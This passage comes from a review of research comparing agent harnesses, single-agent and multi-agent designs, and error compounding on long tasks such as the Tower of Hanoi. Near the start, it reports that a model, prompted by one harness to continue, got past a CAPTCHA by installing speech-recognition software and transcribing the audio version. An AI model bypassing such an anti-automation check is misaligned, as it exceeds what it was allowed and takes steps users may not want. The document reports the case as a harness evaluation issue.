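OpenHands has a different safeguard, which ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly called the editing tool without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but made this mistake four times, and the harness stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi didn't make the mistake there. In Pi, connection errors at the provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs on Terminal-Bench, so some of its failures there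 weren't caused by the model's decisions.

A harness can also raise the score by making the model do something the user may not want. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, and asked the user to solve it. In Pi and DeepSeek Harness, the run then ended with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically told the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the CAPTCHA's audio version and completed the task.

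### Large differences that persist over repeated runs

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every task four times, so chance is a much weaker explanation. The table gives average scores in two of its four harnesses. SWE-bench-45 is a set of 45 bug-fixing tasks, and LOCA-Bench tests planning over long contexts.

| Model | SWE-bench-45, OpenCode | SWE-bench-45, Codex | LOCA-Bench, OpenCode | LOCA-Bench, Codex |
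|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 36.3 |

MiniMax scored 32 points lower on the bug fixes in Codex than in OpenCode, but 66 points higher on the planning tasks. Switching harnesses also reversed its ranking against DeepSeek on the bug fixes. So neither harness is better for all tasks, even with the same model.

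The researchers also recorded whether each run ended normally with a result that the benchmark could score. Ending normally often had little to do with scoring well. On ClawMark, a set of office-style tasks lasting several simulated days, every run of Kimi K2.7 in Codex ended normally, but the average score was 12.0. In OpenCode, only 88 percent of runs ended normally, but the average was 70.4. In Pi, where Kimi also averaged about 12, it said it was about to do something and then did nothing in 40.5 percent of runs. Those runs scored nearly as well as its other Pi runs, so this behavior can't explain the low average.

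*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared which of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite five open-source agents solved, all running on GPT-4o. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. At least one agent solved 184 issues, but all five solved only 52. The best agent therefore missed 37 issues that another agent solved. Hao and colleagues conclude that its harness caused these failures, although they look like failures of the model.

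The best agent's lead of at least nine points is larger than the usual spread between reruns, so the harness probably made a difference. The 37 additional issues are weaker evidence, because five runs of the same harness would also have solved different issues. In Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment, five attempts with one set-up solved nearly twice as many SWE-bench Lite issues as a single attempt. Without reruns, it is unclear how many of the 37 issues needed a different harness rather than just another attempt.

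### Whether stronger models need less harness

Many parts of a harness make up for a model's weaknesses, so a stronger model should need fewer of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) applies this argument to detailed instructions and retrieval tricks, but not to parts that manage context or separate roles. A task that doesn't fit in the context window needs a harness however good the model is. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training on agent tasks matters more than model size, because it teaches a model to recover from errors and decide when to stop.

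Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands scored 13.6 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The smaller room for improvement explains only part of this drop, because OpenHands closed 29 percent of the gap between mini-SWE-agent's score and a perfect score with the older model, but 16 percent with the newer one.

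Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest, or from about 18 issues to 8. With DeepSeek, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest (34.3 percent against 33.7). They suggest that a weak model can't use a complex harness, while a strong one can solve many of the issues without it.

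The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, where the agent must recreate a whole program, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200 programs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3. On GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks require using an existing repository for a practical goal, only models above a certain level of ability gained. One reason may be that issue repair is a familiar task with a fairly fixed procedure, and developers may have trained their models for it.

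Outside programming, a harness can widen the gap between strong and weak models. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that require applying legal rules, with the entire statute either in the prompt or in a file that the model could search from a command line. On tax calculations, one command-line harness raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 30 to 60 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54, but lowered Qwen3.5-35B's from 34 to 11. Some of the weaker models used about four times as many tokens as the strong ones, and any run longer than ten minutes counted as wrong, so the time limit may explain part of their loss.

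*Harness-Zero* (2026) found a similar pattern when a second copy of the model reviewed the agent's steps and could replace them. Compared with a harness made of ordinary code, adding the reviewer raised the score by one point with GPT-5.6 Sol and four with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered it by 12 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model. Qwen replaced 66 percent of the steps it reviewed, and the changes did more harm than good.

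Very small models may need a harness most, provided it suits them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran models that fit on a consumer graphics card on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or writing a report. Mingbird is the harness they built for small models. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Mingbird | Pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-SWE-agent |
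|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

The smallest model scored about as well in Mingbird as a model six times its size did in OpenCode. This result is unstable, since two more measurements of the same set-up gave 0.50 and 0.43. Mingbird's lead over Goose was steadier, at 0.42 in both collections on the ten tasks that ran without technical faults.

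In the other harnesses, small models often stopped without producing anything. Across all five harnesses, 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended without an error message. The completion checks that Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around made no significant difference to its score, but a rule that blocks repeated actions mattered a lot for the smallest model.

The table doesn't establish whether the harness matters less for larger models, because Mingbird's score can hardly rise above 0.97, the small models rarely produce replies in the format that mini-SWE-agent requires, and the 3.7-billion model belongs to a different family from the others. Wang and Huang also describe an experiment in which Starace tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most, although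 Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness.

The claim that stronger models need less harness holds best for familiar tasks that they can already do with a command line. It doesn't hold in general, because some harnesses offer abilities that only a strong model can use. How much a harness helps also depends on limits outside the model, such as a restricted context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness with the context window restricted to 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and intervening when the agent got stuck raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes also helped three other models.

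### Why the studies disagree

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Liu and Han's main results come from SWE-bench Verified, which is old and well known, while Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues included newer and more varied tasks. But novelty can't explain all of it. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and their data ruled out a difference of more than two points between any two harnesses, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a 32-point gap on ordinary bug fixes.

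Small samples make extreme results more likely, so the largest gap among dozens of single runs will usually overstate the true difference, even if some of it is real. Averaging over models can do the opposite and hide large differences. In Liu and Han's averages, OpenCode's loss with one model partly cancels out its lead with another.

Default settings also affect the results. A missing time limit or a low output limit counts as a property of the harness in these comparisons, although a user could quickly change it. Li and colleagues raised OpenHands's output limit before they began because the default in their set-up was only 16,000 tokens. The software that connects a harness to a benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness and model scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one.

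Models may also have learned to work in a particular harness. According to research that Liu and Han cite, models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the same models before fine-tuning varied far less between harnesses. If commercial models were equally specialised, each should do best in its vendor's harness, but the results are mixed. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's own harness solved 21 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, and the other three harnesses solved between 19 and 23.

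## Comparisons of one agent with several

A developer can also split a task among several agents. They often run on the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and the text in their context. Whether splitting the task helps depends on how well it divides and how much information the agents have to exchange.

### Three arrangements

One of Anthropic's example tasks is to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the number of these companies as 65. A single agent looks them up one after another, and its context fills with pages that are no longer useful.

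Independent agents each work alone, and a program merges their results. This is fast because no agent waits for another, but duplicated searches and contradictions go undetected.

A lead agent can instead divide the list, give five workers 13 companies each, and read their reports. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000. If each worker reads 40,000 tokens, the five read 200,000 in total, while the lead reads at most 10,000 tokens of reports. But the lead can't see anything a worker left out of its report.

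In the third arrangement, the agents read and answer one another's messages. They can catch mistakes without a lead agent, but if each agent writes to every other agent, $n$ agents send $n(n-1)$ messages per round, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten.

Dividing the work among several agents can save tokens, because shorter conversations leave less text to resend at each step. If each step adds 500 tokens, 60 steps in one conversation resend about 885,000 tokens in total, while five conversations of 12 steps resend 165,000. Instructions, reports and repeated work use up some or all of the saving.

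### Gains on financial research, losses on planning

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with three-agent teams in all three arrangements, plus a hybrid in which workers have a lead and also talk to one another. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5, and gave every arrangement the same tools and task prompts. They tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using six benchmarks, with one model missing from two of them.

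The table gives average scores in percent on five of the benchmarks. The figures marked "about" are calculated from relative changes.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Lead with workers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over many web pages) | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
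| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, independent agents scored 35.0 percent, one agent 34.4, and a lead agent with workers 27.8. The average relative change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3 percent, but the changes ranged from −70 to +81 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

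The records of individual runs suggest why. When several agents analyse a merger, one can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. None needs the others' results to begin. A single agent tended to cover the same ground one search at a time, without going very deep. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

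The poor results of the independent agents are not evidence against majority voting, because Kim and colleagues joined the agents' outputs together without voting on or comparing them, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. The software and command-line results are also imprecise. Each of those two benchmarks had only 20 tasks, so the confidence interval for one model in one arrangement extends about 20 points either way.

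A more serious difficulty is that the teams had larger budgets. The study describes its token budgets as matched, but its settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, three peers 27 between them, and three workers 45. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the team with a lead took 27.7. That team had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent but about a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial research may therefore come from extra computation. The teams' loss on PlanCraft is more striking because they had more turns available.

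### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict which arrangement works best. Their main rule is that teams stop paying off once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. This is plausible, since a good agent leaves a team less to add, and three newer models fit it on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 went from 45 percent alone to 48 in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. (Picking the best of four teams after seeing the scores flatters the teams a little.)

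The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than the basic analysis suggests. That analysis gives the effect a p-value of 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it treats 260 combinations from only six benchmarks as independent observations. When the researchers corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. The corrected analysis still supported a different claim, that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. Workbench is an exception to the rule, because peers gained 3.5 points there over an agent that already solved 62.9 percent of the tasks.

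The equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations not used to fit it. For the three newer models, it always predicted the hybrid, which was never the best.

Larger teams have their own limit. Across the arrangements, the number of turns $T$ grew with the number of agents $n$ roughly as

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. That is an extrapolation from small teams. In a direct test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier when the agents worked as peers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents building a web application. Total tokens kept rising throughout, though, and a low figure per agent does not mean that the application was any better.

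### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues counted several kinds of error in the records, including omissions and coordination failures. An omission is a failure to use something the agents had already established, and a coordination failure is a misread message or a conflict over who does what.

| Arrangement | Contradictions (%) | Omissions (%) | Coordination failures (%) | Error amplification |
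|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 12.3–18.7 | 15.8–25.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 11.5 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Lead with workers | 9.1 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

A lead agent that compares reports before using them can catch a missing fact or a contradiction, while independent agents' mistakes go unchecked into the merged answer. The hybrid had an error amplification of 5.1, but its coordination failures reached 12.4 percent, presumably because its rules were too complicated for the models to follow.

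The last column estimates, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work follows from failures between agents. Counted in failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have been 17, the figure for independent agents, because a single agent already failed on about half the tasks. Amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the equation included the other measures.

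Checking by other agents can also introduce errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which peer criticism eliminated one agent's correct view. On another question, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking it. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

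### What goes wrong in failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted such failures. Experts read 150 records of seven multi-agent systems at work and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 label 1,642 records using the same list. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77, which is good, but the totals may still contain mistakes.

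| Group | Share of failures (%) | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2 | Repeating a finished step (15.7) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3 | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2) |
| Checking the result | 23.5 | Checking it wrongly (9.1) |

Failing to recognize when to stop (12.4 percent) and not following the task description (11.8 percent) were also common. In one case of withheld information, an agent with access to a phone service had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervising agent, which didn't request it. The supervising agent repeatedly tried to log in and eventually stopped trying.

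People expect failures like that example from a team, but withheld information made up less than 1 percent of the failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up about 2 percent. A single agent can also repeat a step, stop too late or act against its own reasoning. The study had no single-agent runs for comparison, so its percentages can't show how many of these failures come from using several agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a related limit, because it built its own list from incorrect runs only, and the same lapses may be frequent in runs that succeed.

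Small changes can prevent some failures. Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate of ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, by 9.4 percentage points with clearer roles and by 15.6 with a further check against the goal of the task. Other failures have little to do with collaboration. *MASLab* (2025) found that when AgentVerse, another multi-agent system, ran on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, 57 percent of its failures on MATH came from replies in the wrong format. Each message that a program has to read is another chance for a format error. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

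### Research at Anthropic, coding at Cognition

In June 2025, two AI companies published opposite advice within days of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several workers at once and combines their findings. Another agent then adds the citations. The lead saves its plan outside the context so it survives if the conversation grows too long. On the company's internal research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. Running workers and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

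The 90.2 percent is a relative gain on a private test. If the scores were out of 100, the single agent scored at most about 53, so it often fell short on these tasks. They were also the kind of tasks Anthropic had built the multi-agent system to do.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against using several agents. Its co-founder Walden Yan, interviewed in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compares such designs to a game of telephone. Suppose one agent builds the background for a clone of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first may produce scenery in the style of Super Mario and the second a bird that moves wrongly, leaving a third agent to combine them. Each of the first two made choices that its instructions didn't mention and the other couldn't see. Yan's remedy, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is to share the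 full record of an agent's work and not just a message about it. But if every agent reads every record, the design loses most of its saving in context.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also thought that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Agents that edit the same program can break each other's work, which isn't a risk when they read different websites. This agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues on finance and bug fixing.

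By April 2026, Cognition had come to support "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. One of its agents reviews code that another has written. According to ZenML, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58 percent of them severe. Crediting the reviewer with these bugs would require knowing how many the first agent would have found if it had spent the same tokens rereading its own code.

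### How much of the gain is extra tokens

Anthropic's own figures suggest that multi-agent systems may do better because they use more tokens. Its single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in results. This correlation doesn't show that a single agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens. Part of Anthropic's argument is that a single agent couldn't have used that many, because they wouldn't fit in one context window.

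*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* is the most thorough 2026 test to give one agent the same total allowance of thinking tokens as a team. It used four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the team arranged as a sequence, each agent did one step and passed its result to the next. In the team with parallel roles, two agents solved the question, one collected facts and one looked for pitfalls. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

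| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequence | Parallel roles | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the teams beat the single agent only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At limits of 1,000 tokens or more, no team had a higher average than the single agent, which also used fewer of the tokens it was allowed.

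The study explains this with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

Passing information from one agent to the next can lose some of it but can't add any. The errors partly fit this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequence of agents was right on 72. On 23 of the 124, the sequence had reached the right answer in its reasoning and then dropped it.

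The theorem favours a single agent only if it makes good use of its context, so the researchers also damaged the text. The sequence of agents did better than the single agent when they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic.

It also assumes that the messages contain no information from outside $C$. This holds when a question is answered from memory, but not when each worker reads web pages that the lead has not seen. The experiment used no tools, so it did not test the situation in which Anthropic reported its gain.

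Two other comparisons from 2026 don't fill this gap, because the tax study was inconclusive and the machine-learning experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues did not equalize token use between the systems it compared. Extra computation is now the best explanation for most reported gains on questions that fit comfortably in one context. For wide searches, it is still one of two possible explanations, but using more tokens is clearly not enough to produce a large gain. On BrowseComp-Plus, the lead agent and its workers took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and scored 0.1 points higher.

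## Experiments that lengthen the task

Splitting a task among agents also shortens each agent's part. How much this should help depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as a task gets longer. Several experiments measure this decline by varying the number of steps while keeping the kind of step the same.

### What a small error rate does over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. At 99 percent per step, that is 37 percent for 100 steps. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$ is

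$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly shows on a benchmark of short tasks, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

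The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes. If a test suite lets the agent fix nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

Real errors are also not independent, which can raise or lower the completion rate. Suppose 98 of the 100 steps are trivial and the model gets each of the other two right half the time. Its average accuracy is 99 percent, but it completes the task 25 percent of the time. Suppose instead that half of all runs go perfectly and the other half have 98 percent accuracy per step. The average is again 99 percent, but the model completes 57 percent of its runs. Average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will do on a long task.

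### Worked examples on longer problems

If a model learns a method from a worked example, and the method works at any length, the model should be able to solve problems longer than the example. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging labelled blocks. In the easiest version, all the blocks start on the table and the model has to build one stack in a given order. It only needs to find the bottom block and keep adding the next one. The examples showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had between 3 and 20. These were the percentages solved.

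| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples of building a stack from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The examples helped a lot on average, but accuracy fell quickly once the stacks were taller than the ones in the prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the examples and did not learn a procedure. They also conclude that only the most specialised prompt worked, but their figures don't support this. The general method did nearly as well with GPT-4 and better with Claude.

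They also argue that compounding errors were not the cause, but their experiment doesn't rule them out. They tested models on nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different operations can occur, and five models got all of them right when tested one at a time. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. But an operation is harder in the middle of a long calculation, where the model also has to keep track of what it has already done. In Blocksworld, *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found that models had trouble keeping track of where the blocks were while they carried out a plan.

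Coin flips were the exception. Given a list of people who did or did not flip a coin, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90 percent until the list reached 31. The model only has to remember heads or tails, so a longer list doesn't make any one step harder.

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced an early remedy, least-to-most prompting, which divides the problem. The model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order, and the program adds each answer to the prompt for the next one. To join the last letters of four words, for example, the model would join those of the first two, then add the third word's last letter, then the fourth's, so each step is about as hard as the one before. The method depends on the model choosing useful subproblems, and a wrong early answer carries over into all the later ones.

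### Following a plan that the prompt supplies

A model that fails on a long problem may have planned badly or made mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues took planning out of the task. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If *apple* is 12 and *chair* is −30, the right replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and −18.

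All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting every total right through 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5 percent per turn. The models almost never had trouble looking up numbers or adding two numbers when they did only one of these. They had difficulty doing both while keeping a running total, which is another reason to doubt the argument from the 118 operations.

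Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Either the growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier replies was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so after many wrong sums it is likely to produce another.

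Larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones, but reasoning models were less susceptible. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, although this works only because the current total contains everything the next step needs. Asking models to recheck their past work was less reliable. It helped some models at first, but the checking filled up the context, and reasoning models made new mistakes while checking.

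This task is very artificial, so the researchers also went through published records of failed agent runs to see whether agents behave similarly. They judged that about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld, 33 percent in WebShop and 20 percent in GAIA resembled self-conditioning, for instance because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent might repeat a mistake for other reasons.

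In a second test, each model received many words at once and had to return only the final total. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not reliably handle more than six. When they reasoned in writing, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps.

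### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

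In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped sharply at around seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. Near this point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a limit on the models' ability to reason.

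Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured whether models would write out long lists of moves. Some models had described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for solutions with only 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for precise figures. He also found that larger versions of another puzzle in the study, which involves getting pairs of people across a river, had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the impossible puzzles.

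In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They also showed that the output limit can't explain the collapse. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves and fits easily within the limit, but the models typically made their first wrong move after 40 or 50. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early by choice. But stopping early doesn't explain why their lists of moves contained illegal ones.

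However, a model's success rate can collapse suddenly even if its error rate per move stays constant, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.3 percent per move. With the same accuracy, it would solve 43 percent of puzzles with seven disks and 3 percent with nine. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

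The two sides measured different things. Models that can write the program clearly have access to the method, although solutions to this puzzle are common online. The same models could not carry it out by hand for a few hundred moves. Anyone who needs the moves is better off asking for the program and running it. The experiment is more informative about tasks whose steps a program can't do.

### A million moves without an error

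In November 2025, a system called MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it around GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

Each call makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns its move and the new position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so old mistakes can't influence the model. The program discards any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such replies often came from confused reasoning. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has $k$ more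 votes than any other.

The effect of this rule is easy to work out if only two answers are possible, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a series that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, which means that

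$$P(\text{wrong decision}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the odds in favour of the right answer are $99^k$ to one.

| Lead required | Votes per move, on average | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote adds about one call per move and divides the number of errors by 99. MAKER required a lead of three votes, which was enough because its accuracy per move was above 99 percent.

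The method depends on short steps. If one call had to make 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the program would take a very long time to collect matching votes. Majority voting on whole answers has the same weakness on long tasks.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, and they mostly were. In two trial runs over 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, however, more moves than expected started with two wrong votes, and one move needed 18 votes. In that position, the third peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In the wrong replies, the model repeatedly read the list from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top one. Discarding badly formatted replies reduced such shared errors. But if the model had made this mistake more than half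 the time, the vote would probably have gone to the wrong move, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the result.

Voting helped much less in the running-total task, where Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote in every turn and saw only a marginal gain. Their model answered without written reasoning, and all the votes in a turn were based on the same history, including its mistakes. In MAKER, the model wrote out its reasoning for each vote and started from a position that earlier votes had already checked.

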